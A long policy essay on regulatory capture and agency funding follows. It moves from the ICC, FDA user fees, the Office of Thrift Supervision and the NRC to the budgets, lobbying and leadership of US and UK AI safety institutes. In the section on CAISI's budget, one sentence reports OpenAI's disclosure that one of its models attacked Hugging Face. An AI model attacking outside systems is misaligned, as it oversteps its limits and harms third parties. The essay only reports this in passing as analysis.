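Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to protect farmers and other shippers from the railroads. The railroads and the courts opposed it. From 1911 through 1917, the ICC refused or sharply cut most of the railroads' requests for general rate increases.

Huntington thought an agency had to keep more political support than opposition, and had to find new supporters when the old ones lost strength. The Interstate Commerce Commission once changed supporters in this way. By the end of the First World War it had stopped the railroads' worst abuses, so shippers had less reason to stay active, and farmers had less political weight as more people moved to cities. The railroads had decided they could live with regulation, and the commission turned to them for support.

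That support was effective. In 1950 President Harry Truman proposed giving the chairmen of six commissions more administrative authority. Railroad witnesses dominated the hearings, and the Senate blocked the plan for the ICC by 66 votes to 13. Huntington wrote that the other five commissions "succumbed", but he noted in a footnote that the Senate also blocked the plan for the Federal Communications Commission.

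He argued that the ICC made favorable decisions in return for this support. With 1913 as 100, freight rates stood at about 165 from 1924 to 1929, and wholesale prices at about 140. When prices fell by more than 30 percent between 1929 and 1932, the ICC granted "emergency" increases that left freight rates slightly higher.

The clearest case is trucking, which was taking the railroads' business. The ICC wrote in 1932 that almost nobody wanted it to protect shippers from high truck charges. The demand for regulation came chiefly from railroads, which wanted a minimum charge for trucking. Congress gave the ICC control over trucks in 1935, over the objections of the main farm organizations and most industrial shippers.

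The commission then let railroads set some competitive rates by a different method from truckers. Suppose carrying a load adds $60 to a carrier's costs, and the load's share of fixed costs such as garages and offices is $40. The trucker had to charge $100, but the railroad could take the load for $60 and recover its fixed costs from customers who had no alternative.

Coastal shipping suffered more, and its fleet fell from 235 ships in 1939 to 78 in 1949. The war had suspended coastal service, but Huntington blamed the ICC for letting railroads keep the low rates that made the service hard to resume.

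By 1952 most other transport interests distrusted the commission. Truckers wanted to break it up, airlines had kept it out of aviation, and the Agriculture Department regularly opposed it in rate cases. A transportation office that Truman had created in the Commerce Department was taking over leadership of policy. Huntington called the ICC's condition marasmus, a medical term for wasting away, and recommended abolishing it as an independent agency.

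Charles Morgan, a research analyst at the ICC, objected that a rate increase is not a favor if the railroads need it to provide adequate service. He also listed decisions that had angered the railroads. Huntington replied in *The ICC Re-examined* (1953) that he had described who gained and had not judged whether the policy was wise. That is hard to reconcile with the article he was defending, which accused the commission of "masquerading as an impartial tribunal". But Morgan's list doesn't refute Huntington, since a client can lose some cases and still be treated better than its competitors.

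### Forty-three years of decline

Huntington was right that Congress would abolish the ICC, but it took until 1995. Most of the agency's decline in staff came after 1978, rather than steadily over the decades. According to *Abolishing a Federal Agency* (Hogue 2024), the ICC had 2,301 employees in 1948 and 2,168 in 1978, a drop of only 6 percent. By 1993 it had 647.

The collapse followed deregulation, which Congress began in the 1970s and greatly extended in 1980 for both railroads and trucks. By then many railroads were losing money and wanted to set their own rates. Penn Central, one of the largest, had gone bankrupt in 1970. Trucking companies had become the ICC's defenders, because its limits on new operating rights protected the firms that already had them. The American Trucking Associations and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, fought the 1980 trucking law and lost. So the commission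 did find new supporters after 1952, as Huntington had said it must, but it again relied on firms that wanted protection from competition.

Members of Congress had introduced bills to abolish the ICC since at least 1970, with little result. In 1993 and 1994 the leaders of the committees that wrote its laws still supported it, so its opponents in both parties used the appropriations process to cut its budget and promised further cuts. The Clinton administration and the committees then wrote a law to close it, the *ICC Termination Act of 1995* (U.S. Congress, 1995), which became law on December 29. The Los Angeles Times (1996) described the ICC as an agency that had once protected farmers from price-gouging but that people increasingly saw as an obstacle to business.

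The Interstate Commerce Commission's dependence on the railroads can't fully explain why Congress closed it. Congress had closed the Civil Aeronautics Board ten years earlier, although the airlines were growing and had opposed deregulation. Politicians had come to believe in competition, which threatened any agency whose main service was limiting it. Dependence on industry still mattered because few shippers or travelers had a reason to defend either agency.

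### Do regulators grow old?

Marver Bernstein gave a more general explanation in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), arguing that regulatory commissions pass through four stages. During gestation, reformers campaign for a law. In its youth, the commission is eager but inexperienced and faces a better organized industry. By the time the commission matures, the public has lost interest, and it comes to care about the industry's health. In old age, the commission protects the industry from change until a scandal or crisis forces reform.

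The ICC fits this fairly well. Members of Congress introduced railroad bills for nearly twenty years before the 1887 law, and the commission was at its most aggressive while farmers and shippers still supported it. But the historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1965 that railroad leaders had wanted federal regulation from the beginning, in which case the commission had no real youth. The commission refused rate increases between 1911 and 1917, which counts against Kolko's argument, at least for those years.

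Other agencies fit Bernstein's stages less well. The Civil Aeronautics Board protected the airlines from the start and dismantled its own controls when it was about forty, an age at which Bernstein would have expected it to resist change. Weingast noted that one side of the Federal Communications Commission had encouraged competition in telephone service for over a decade, while another had hindered competition in broadcasting for nearly twenty years. Both sides were the same age, so age can't explain the difference. Bernstein's stages also assume that the public cares at first and then stops, but in Wilson's client politics the public never organized.

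Huntington's explanation is better because it depends on who supports an agency, not how long it has existed. An agency can recover if it finds different supporters.

### When industry backing helps

Industry support is most likely to lengthen an agency's life when firms benefit from the agency doing its job properly. If the EPA had given the Energy Star label to every dishwasher, makers of efficient ones would have had little reason to defend the label. The railroads, by contrast, benefited when the ICC favored them, and each favor gave truckers or shipowners a reason to want a different regulator.

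The mix of backers also matters, because appliance makers, builders and local governments are unlikely to decline together or to want the same concession. An agency backed by one industry depends on that industry staying powerful and continuing to want regulation, and by the 1970s the railroads did neither.

Even strong backers, like NIST's defenders, will protect only what they use. They can also do little if their allies sit on one committee while opponents control the budget from another.

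An AI institute that depends on frontier developers is closer to the ICC's position in the 1920s than in 1952, because frontier developers are in a growing industry. In the 1920s, nearly all commercial freight went by rail, and relying on the railroads looked sensible. An early warning sign would be other AI companies asking to deal with a different agency, as truckers did once they had concluded that the ICC was the railroads' agency.

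## Fees and other money from the regulated industry

Opponents of the Interstate Commerce Commission shrank it by cutting its budget, which came from taxpayers rather than from the railroads and truckers that supported it. Other agencies charge the firms they regulate user fees, which pay for part or all of an agency's work. This income can be harder for a hostile appropriations committee to cut.

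Suppose a town charges building owners $200 a year for each of its 500 elevators, which raises $100,000 for an inspection office. If the law lets the office spend this money directly, a mayor can't reduce inspections by cutting its budget. If the money goes to the town treasury first, the council still decides each year how much the office gets. Paying the fee also gives owners a reason to complain when inspections are late. But if one landlord owns 300 of the elevators, he supplies $60,000, and the office has to worry about losing that money if he persuades the council to let owners hire private inspectors instead.

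### What drug companies pay for

For years, critics complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took too long to approve new drugs. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992, companies would pay fees in exchange for the FDA hiring more reviewers and committing to deadlines. In fiscal year 2025, an application with clinical data cost $4.3 million, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*, and the annual fee on a marketed product was just over $400,000. A company with ten such products that submitted two applications would have paid about $12.6 million.

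Reviews got faster. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) compares an average of more than 29 months in 1992 with medians today of 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority drugs. This comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because a few very slow reviews raise an average much more than a median. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives averages for both dates, 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, still a drop of about 40 percent.

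Fees now cover nearly 51 percent of the FDA's total budget, which the law firm Nelson Mullins' *FDA's Budget Proposals Seek to Increase User Fees, Advance MAHA Agenda* calls a historic high. The FDA's human drugs program depends on fees even more, with taxpayers supplying only 35 percent of its money, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026).

Congress wanted the fees to add to taxpayers' money, not replace it. Under a provision called the trigger, the FDA can collect fees only if Congress keeps its own funding above a set baseline, as the American Action Forum's *Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement* explains. Suppose the baseline is $300 million and taxpayers supply 35 percent of the program's budget. A committee that cut the appropriation to $250 million would save $50 million, but the FDA would lose about $560 million in fees. The trigger therefore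 gives drug companies a reason to defend the taxpayers' share too.

Even with these fees, the FDA is subject to the yearly budget process. Its annual appropriation also sets how much it may collect in fees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget*.

### A renewal every five years

Congress must renew the fees every five years and has done so six times since 1992. The current law expires on September 30, 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the companies over what it will do with the money. The latest talks took more than a year, and the FDA published the proposed agreement in August 2026. It must send Congress a final version by January 15, 2027, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The FDA could not keep its reviewers without the money, so Congress treats the renewal as a bill that must pass, and members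 attach other changes to drug regulation to it, according to Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026).

The 2026 negotiations show what paying clients can do for an agency. In February, industry representatives asked why the fee program's payroll had risen in 2025 even though the FDA had cut staff that year, according to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII*. The proposed agreement would reserve enough money for hiring and keeping drug reviewers to bring staffing back to about its 2025 level. RAPS reported that both main drug industry associations support it. Drug companies have negotiated over staffing directly with the FDA, though Congress still has to pass the renewal. AHRQ's defenders, by contrast, got Congress to appropriate money but could not make officials spend it.

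The companies also want something in return for their fees. In October 2026 the Chamber of Commerce warned that a lapse in the fees would slow reviews, and in the same letter complained that the FDA rejects too many applications it later approves. The Chamber endorsed new meetings where companies and reviewers could settle problems with factories before those problems delay a decision. Such meetings could help patients as well as companies.

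Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has claimed that drug companies use the fees to push the FDA toward approvals. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance replies that the FDA has become more likely to reject drugs over the past ten years. This is some evidence against Kennedy's claim, but companies could also be submitting weaker applications. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, says in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind* that the fee pays for timely reviews but "does not buy yes". Companies may influence the timing of decisions more than the outcomes.

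### Approvals just before the deadline

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) tested how the deadlines affected the FDA's decisions. The agency had promised to decide nine out of ten applications on time, and missing that goal put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk. The deadline for standard drugs was 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997. Priority drugs, which either clearly improve on existing treatments or treat diseases that have no satisfactory one, had a six-month deadline.

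A study of 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 estimated the chance of approval in each month of review for drugs not yet approved. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it had fallen nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before the fees, the chance was lower in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth. For standard drugs, the chance peaked in the twelfth month under the 12-month deadline, and in the tenth month after the deadline moved to 10 months. That shift is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

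They then compared the safety records of 337 drugs approved after the deadlines began. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a black-box warning, the FDA's strongest safety label, and 6.92 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. If 5 in 100 drugs approved at other times got a new black-box warning, odds 3.27 times as high would mean about 15 in 100 for those approved just before a deadline. Withdrawals are rare, so the 6.92 figure is probably based on few drugs.

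One possible reason is that reviewers hurried the last stage, when they settle the label and plans for managing risks. Another is that difficult drugs take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. But then drugs approved after the deadline, which are in the comparison group, should be even riskier. The study also adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. It did not randomly assign drugs to approval dates, though, so it can't rule out other differences between them.

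The FDA disputed an earlier version of the safety finding, which Carpenter and two other colleagues published in 2008, saying it could not reproduce their numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug center, added that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If he was right, few drugs approved at other times were left for comparison. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later reported in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 article had errors in its data and left out explanatory factors. After correcting for both, they found the link between deadlines and safety problems "neither robust nor statistically significant".

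Throckmorton's remark supports the finding that approvals bunch before deadlines, so the remaining dispute is over whether the bunching makes drugs less safe. The 2008 study recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", as quoted in Psychiatric Times. This would keep the extra reviewers that fees pay for without tying the money to deadlines.

### A regulator with a largest constituent

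The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had more control of its money than the FDA does. Congress created it in 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, to supervise thrifts, which are banks that mostly lend for housing. It received no annual appropriation and funded itself by charging thrifts fees that rose with their size.

Washington Mutual, the largest thrift, supplied 12 to 15 percent of the Office of Thrift Supervision's revenue, according to a 2011 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Between 2004 and 2008, the agency's examiners found more than 500 serious deficiencies there, but the agency did little to make the bank fix them. In an email, its director, John Reich, called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent." Washington Mutual's collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history.

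Banks could also change regulators by changing their type of charter, so a strict supervisor risked losing fees to a more lenient one. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved to the OTS in 2007 from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress abolished the OTS and gave most of its work to the Comptroller's office. Thrifts could keep their charter under a different agency, as the appliance makers who defended the Energy Star label could keep the label.

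Dependence on fees does not fully explain why the OTS failed. The Comptroller's office was also funded by charges to banks, and it survived and took over duties from the OTS. OTS leaders may have been lenient because they believed in light regulation. The fees did make strict decisions expensive for the agency.

### Fees without control of the money

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges reactor owners annual fees and bills by the hour for reviews and inspections. Since 1990 Congress has required it to recover most or nearly all of its budget this way. But the fees go to the Treasury, and the commission can spend only what Congress appropriates.

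In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that wrote the NRC's budget, threatened to cut it by about a third because he thought the NRC regulated too heavily. Industry fees covered nearly all of the budget, so the cut would have saved taxpayers very little, but the fees did not protect the NRC from the threat. By 2000 the NRC had a new system for overseeing reactors that concentrated on the most important risks.

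Hourly billing also gives companies a reason to resent careful reviews, since each extra question adds to the bill. The problem with annual fees is that they can rise when other reactors close. If 100 reactors share $300 million in costs, each owes $3 million. If ten close and the costs stay the same, the remaining 90 owe about $3.3 million each. Congress limited the annual fee per reactor in 2018, which gave companies some protection against such increases.

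Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges a supervisory fee to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The total covers the Commission's estimated costs, and a company's share depends largely on its number of users. No company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide annual profit. A company that reports a loss pays nothing, and Meta complained that this left others to pay too much.

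Meta and TikTok sued, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set their fees for 2023. The court ruled that the Commission should have adopted its method for counting users in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament or the member states can block, rather than in the decisions charging each company. The court didn't cancel the fee itself. It left the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after its judgment became final, so that the Commission could adopt the method properly.

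| Fee system | Who decides on spending | What payers can do |
|---|---|---|
| US drug reviews | Congress, every year | Bargain over the renewal every five years |
| Office of Thrift Supervision | The agency | Move to another regulator |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Congress, every year | Ask Congress to cut the agency or limit the fees |
| EU platform supervision | The Commission, within the EU budget | Challenge the calculation in court |

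### Company money in AI oversight

Both AI institutes run on government money. Transformer reported that CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, which included its $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. If nothing replaces the loan when it ends, CAISI will lose a third of that funding.

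UK AISI takes company money for the Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers working on how to keep AI systems acting as people intend. The project began in July 2025 with £15 million and backers that included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business, the charity Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian AI safety institute. In February 2026 OpenAI pledged £5.6 million and Microsoft joined, bringing the fund to about £27 million.

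OpenAI's pledge is about a fifth of the fund, but less than a tenth of what UK AISI spends in a year. The money goes to researchers, not to the staff who test OpenAI's models, so withdrawing it would not stop a test. A weaker dependence remains, because officials who hope for another pledge have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Researchers who receive the grants may also hesitate to criticize the donors.

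A draft American law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would go much further. Obernolte wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. It would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI and let the institute charge fees to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and to the auditors it licensed. The fees could not exceed CAISI's costs, and the director could spend them from a separate account "without further appropriation". On paper, CAISI would have more freedom to spend its fees than the FDA has.

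The freedom would be brief, because the whole section that establishes CAISI would expire three years after becoming law. Developers could then bargain over whether the institute should have a legal basis, as well as over the fees. Transformer reported that by July 2026 the draft's chances in this Congress were poor, because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state laws.

Every six months, the draft would also require each large developer to hire a private auditor, called an "independent verification organization" and licensed by CAISI. The auditor would examine the company's safety practices and report to CAISI, which could order extra audits to check the auditor's findings. CAISI could revoke the license of an auditor that lost its independence from the industry or approved models that turned out to be unsafe. But developers would choose and pay their own auditors, and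 they would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

An auditor with three clients that each paid $5 million would lose a third of its income if one left. The auditor would struggle to replace that client because there are so few large developers, and the other clients would know why the first had left. The draft also protects licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits if a model they reviewed causes a catastrophe. This might encourage more firms to become auditors, but it removes one reason to be strict, so the threat of losing a license would have to be the main thing keeping them strict.

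State laws have not solved this problem either. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors, but leaves the hiring to the developers.

### Dividing $100 million

If CAISI raised $100 million a year entirely from fees, the burden on developers would be tiny. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both are unaudited estimates of what a company would earn in a year at its recent pace. If only these two paid, they would share the fee in proportion to $135 billion:

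- The rate would be $100 million ÷ $135 billion, or about 0.074 percent. That is 74 cents for every $1,000 of revenue.
- OpenAI would pay about $52 million, or 52 percent.
- Anthropic would pay about $48 million, or 48 percent.

If OpenAI's revenue were really $50 billion, its share would be about 43 percent. Including Google's parent company, Alphabet, with about $400 billion in revenue in 2025, and Meta, with about $200 billion, would lower the rate to about 0.014 percent. Alphabet would pay 54 percent, Meta 27 percent, OpenAI a little under 10 percent and Anthropic about 9 percent. Most of Alphabet's share would come from its advertising revenue, which has little to do with what its AI models cost to test. Other developers would also have to pay, so these shares are upper estimates.

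In both versions, the largest payer supplies more than half the money, about four times the share that Washington Mutual supplied to the OTS. A payment of $52 million would hardly matter to OpenAI, but CAISI would lose half its budget if the payment stopped, and this imbalance would give OpenAI influence over CAISI.

### Weakening the payers' hold

A limit on each company's share would help. With a 30 percent limit in the four-company version, Alphabet and Meta would pay $30 million each, and OpenAI and Anthropic would split the remaining $40 million. No single company could then remove more than 30 percent of the budget by leaving or winning a lawsuit. But a limit would shift costs onto the smaller developers, much as Meta complained that the EU's rules shifted costs onto profitable platforms. Basing the limit on profit would make this worse, since an AI developer can have high revenue and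 still report a loss.

Savings also help. The FDA carries balances from one year to the next so that it can plan hiring and computer upgrades. An institute with a year's costs in reserve could keep testing while a payer disputed a bill.

Another approach is to stop developers from choosing their examiners. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would use money from an industry fee to accredit auditors and assign them to audits. It argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by testers they select. This overlooks testing by UK AISI and CAISI, although developers can refuse it. The paper also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, which is why it would have the government oversee private auditors instead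 of doing all the work itself.

The fee would be optional, however, so a developer that expected a bad result could avoid being assigned an auditor by not paying, unless customers or the law gave it a reason to join. The proposal compares its plan to financial auditing, which an independent board oversees. Thousands of public companies have to pay that board's fee, so no single one can threaten its budget. But the companies choose their own auditors, so the comparison supports accrediting auditors more than assigning them.

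The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid the firms that checked their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly chose a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed amount from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than the ordinary ones to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

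The factories polluted less when they could no longer choose who measured them, but the experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from assignment alone. It is also easier to repeat a test on a smokestack than on an AI model, where two competent testers may disagree about whether a dangerous ability exists.

A company paying for tests would probably want a promise that they would finish within the 30 days that Trump's June 2026 order envisages. If the institute's fee income depended on keeping that promise, its testers would face the same pressure in the last week that FDA reviewers face in the last month before a deadline.

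None of these designs deals with access to the models. The draft act would give licensed auditors a legal right to a large developer's records, staff and systems, but it describes CAISI's assessments as relying on public or "voluntarily provided information". A developer could pay its fee and still keep its newest model from CAISI's testers.

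## What developers' support has done for government AI institutes

Developers give CAISI access to their models but no money, so their political support has mostly consisted of requests to Congress and the White House. Since 2024, they and their trade associations have asked for a law, a larger budget and CAISI's survival. So far they have got only CAISI's survival, which others also wanted.

### What companies asked for

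In October 2024, two weeks before the presidential election, more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofit groups asked congressional leaders to write the US AI Safety Institute into law by the end of the year. The advocacy group ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, organized the letter. The signers included OpenAI and Anthropic, which had agreed in August to let the institute test their models. Committees in both chambers had already approved bipartisan bills to do so, including Representative Jay Obernolte's in the House. Some conservatives objected, including Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who wanted to remove diversity programs from the Senate version. Congress passed neither bill.

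Early in 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan. Anthropic's submission asked the administration to preserve the US AI Safety Institute and build on its testing agreements. OpenAI's submission suggested "reimagining" the institute as a single point of contact with the federal government. Companies that voluntarily shared information through it would get relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. Anthropic was mainly defending a testing service, while OpenAI also wanted relief from state regulation in return, much as the railroads had wanted federal regulation to override the states.

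In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick kept the institute and made it industry's main point of contact. That role resembles the "front door" OpenAI had proposed, although OpenAI did not get the relief from state laws it wanted. The resemblance doesn't prove influence, because an administration that wanted to please business could easily have had the same idea.

The Software & Information Industry Association endorsed the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers for more money and support for CAISI, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

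| Request | Who made it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write the institute into law, 2024 | More than 60 companies and groups | No law |
| Preserve it, 2025 | Anthropic | It survived under a new name |
| Make it a front door and limit state laws, 2025 | OpenAI | It became industry's contact point, without the limit |
| Pass the Senate bill, 2026 | A software trade association | No law |
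| More money, 2026 | OpenAI | No increase yet |

No frontier developer appears to have publicly asked Congress to close CAISI. A company that disliked its tests could decline them, which is easier than starting a fight over $10 million. Frontier developers have more often stayed silent than opposed it. For example, none signed the April 2026 letter about NIST's budget under its own name. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI test their models, but that is different from lobbying for its budget.

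### The companies' campaign money

AI companies and investors have spent far more on elections than CAISI receives. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that began in August 2025, said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally. The group wants a single national AI policy instead of separate state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's law on frontier models.

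Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports stronger AI safeguards. The group's leaders include Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who also heads ARI. A committee tied to the group backed Bores. Meta set up its own committees for state elections.

The $125 million would cover CAISI's appropriation for twelve and a half years, and Anthropic's gift alone would cover it for two. The donors were fighting over what the law will require of developers, which CAISI, as a voluntary testing office, doesn't decide. But the donations show that developers and investors can spend heavily on AI policy when they think the stakes are high, so a lack of money doesn't explain their limited effort for CAISI.

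The rivalry also makes industry support harder to use. A member of Congress who votes for stronger oversight may please one group of AI donors and provoke another, even if neither group objects to CAISI.

### A bill that nearly everyone supports

Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law, H.R. 9363, won a unanimous vote in the House Science Committee in June 2026. It would provide $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032 and rename the institute again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call. It also orders a study of whether the institute should leave NIST. Some lawmakers worry that the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, has a mission to promote economic growth that could conflict with testing for danger. They have discussed the Energy, Defense and State departments as alternatives, Transformer reports.

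Obernolte offered amendments to raise the amount to $100 million and remove a limit on hiring technical experts, then withdrew both. He said he did not yet know how much CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger sum, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Despite its unusually broad support, the bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September, and neither had any other AI bill from the committee. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". He and Trahan had divided their 269-page Great American AI Act into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December.

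Recombining the bills could bring back most Democrats' objection to the original draft, which would override, for three years, state laws on how companies develop AI models. H.R. 9363 has no such provision, which helps explain the unanimous vote, but as a separate bill it needs someone to give it floor time. The wider package would get more attention but also more opponents.

The House and Senate bills expire when the new Congress convenes in January, so if neither has passed by then, their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 votes if everyone is present, so without Trump's signature, Democrats would need as many as 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

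A veto of a simple authorization seems unlikely, since Trump's own science adviser has supported one. The more serious risk for CAISI is that the new majority wants something else. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, the part of the package that sets safety rules for developers, and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several other proposals:

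- Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wants NIST to lead a process for testing and verifying models, which could give CAISI much more to do.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a new federal agency.
- Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan also wants an independent AI safety agency.

A new agency might take over CAISI's work and staff, or it might do the testing and leave CAISI the standards work. Under the Gottheimer and Lawler bill, the National Security Agency's reviews could last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow that agency's recommendations to release a model, according to MeriTalk. Developers that dislike these plans would have a new reason to defend CAISI as the milder option.

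Support is also growing in Congress, where a cross-party group of House members started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. It already has more than two dozen members. The industry is adjusting too. Two days after the election, the tech policy coalition Chamber of Progress called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

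### Ten million dollars, three times

Congress gave the institute $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. With inflation of about 3 percent a year, the third payment would buy roughly 6 percent less than the first. The 2026 law provides "up to" $10 million, so the Commerce Department may spend less.

If a specialist in testing AI models costs the government $300,000 a year, including benefits and office space, $10 million pays for 33 people and leaves almost nothing for computing. The companies whose models they test can offer the same people far more. In July 2026, a day after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Obernolte questioned Kratsios, the White House science adviser, in Congress. Kratsios said CAISI needed to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" and could "certainly benefit from more resources".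 Obernolte said the final figure should be closer to $100 million.

A leading developer, the president's science adviser and both parties on the Science Committee all wanted CAISI to have more money, but none of them controls the appropriation, and NIST's total budget was heading down. NIST has $1.85 billion in 2026. For 2027, the president requested $854 million and a House subcommittee approved $1.3 billion, according to *House panel reins in Trump’s proposed cuts to science funding* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026).

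Much of the difference is earmarks, the money that members of Congress direct to particular projects. Taking them out gives a better idea of what is left for NIST's own work:

| | Total | Earmarks | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 budget | $1,850 million | $662 million | $1,188 million |
| House bill for 2027 | $1,300 million | $275 million | $1,025 million |
| President's request for 2027 | $854 million | None | $854 million |

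The House bill would cut the remainder by about 14 percent, and the president's request would cut it by about 28 percent. Appropriators could still raise CAISI's share, but all the extra money would come from laboratories that have their own defenders.

The full House committee adopted the bill by 32 votes to 28, according to Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026), which expected later negotiations to bring the House and Senate figures closer together. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the Senate's version on November 12, along with four other bills. Late that month, Congress had not agreed on overall totals, and the White House was already asking for exceptions in the next stopgap bill. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* mentions exceptions for munitions, a battleship and missile defense.

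Stopgap bills normally continue the previous year's rate of spending. Under one, CAISI would keep receiving money at a rate of $10 million a year until appropriators acted, even if Congress passed H.R. 9363. That would spare CAISI from a cut, but it couldn't plan to hire anyone.

### Directors, reports and the White House

CAISI's leadership has been less stable than its budget. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director.

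Burns's removal is evidence that ties to a supportive developer can hurt an institute. Anthropic had asked the administration to keep the institute, and a background at Anthropic would normally be a good qualification for testing models. But the company was on bad terms with the White House, and the institute lost a director because of it. An agency that recruits from a handful of companies gains their expertise but can also be drawn into their disputes.

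The administration also made important decisions about AI models with little involvement from CAISI. In 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. But Transformer attributes the decision to a contest for influence among people close to the president, including Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

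This gives a developer a reason not to put much effort into CAISI. If a company's release date depends on the Treasury secretary, its lobbyists will want to meet with the Treasury secretary. CAISI can tell the company about a flaw in its model but can't decide whether the model goes on sale.

In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. The order to stop publishing assessments came in June, and members of Congress began asking about the order in August. OpenAI had made its request for money and support by then, but the Associated Press does not report that OpenAI asked for publication to resume.

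CAISI's informal reporting to the White House became public in November, and people disagree about how much harm it would do. Some critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. An adviser who hears about a dangerous flaw the day CAISI finds it can act faster than one who reads about it in a report, but the public may never hear about it.

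Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy organization, objects to the secrecy. He points out that Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Toh thinks this treats model safety as a security matter for officials to decide in private and neglects consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

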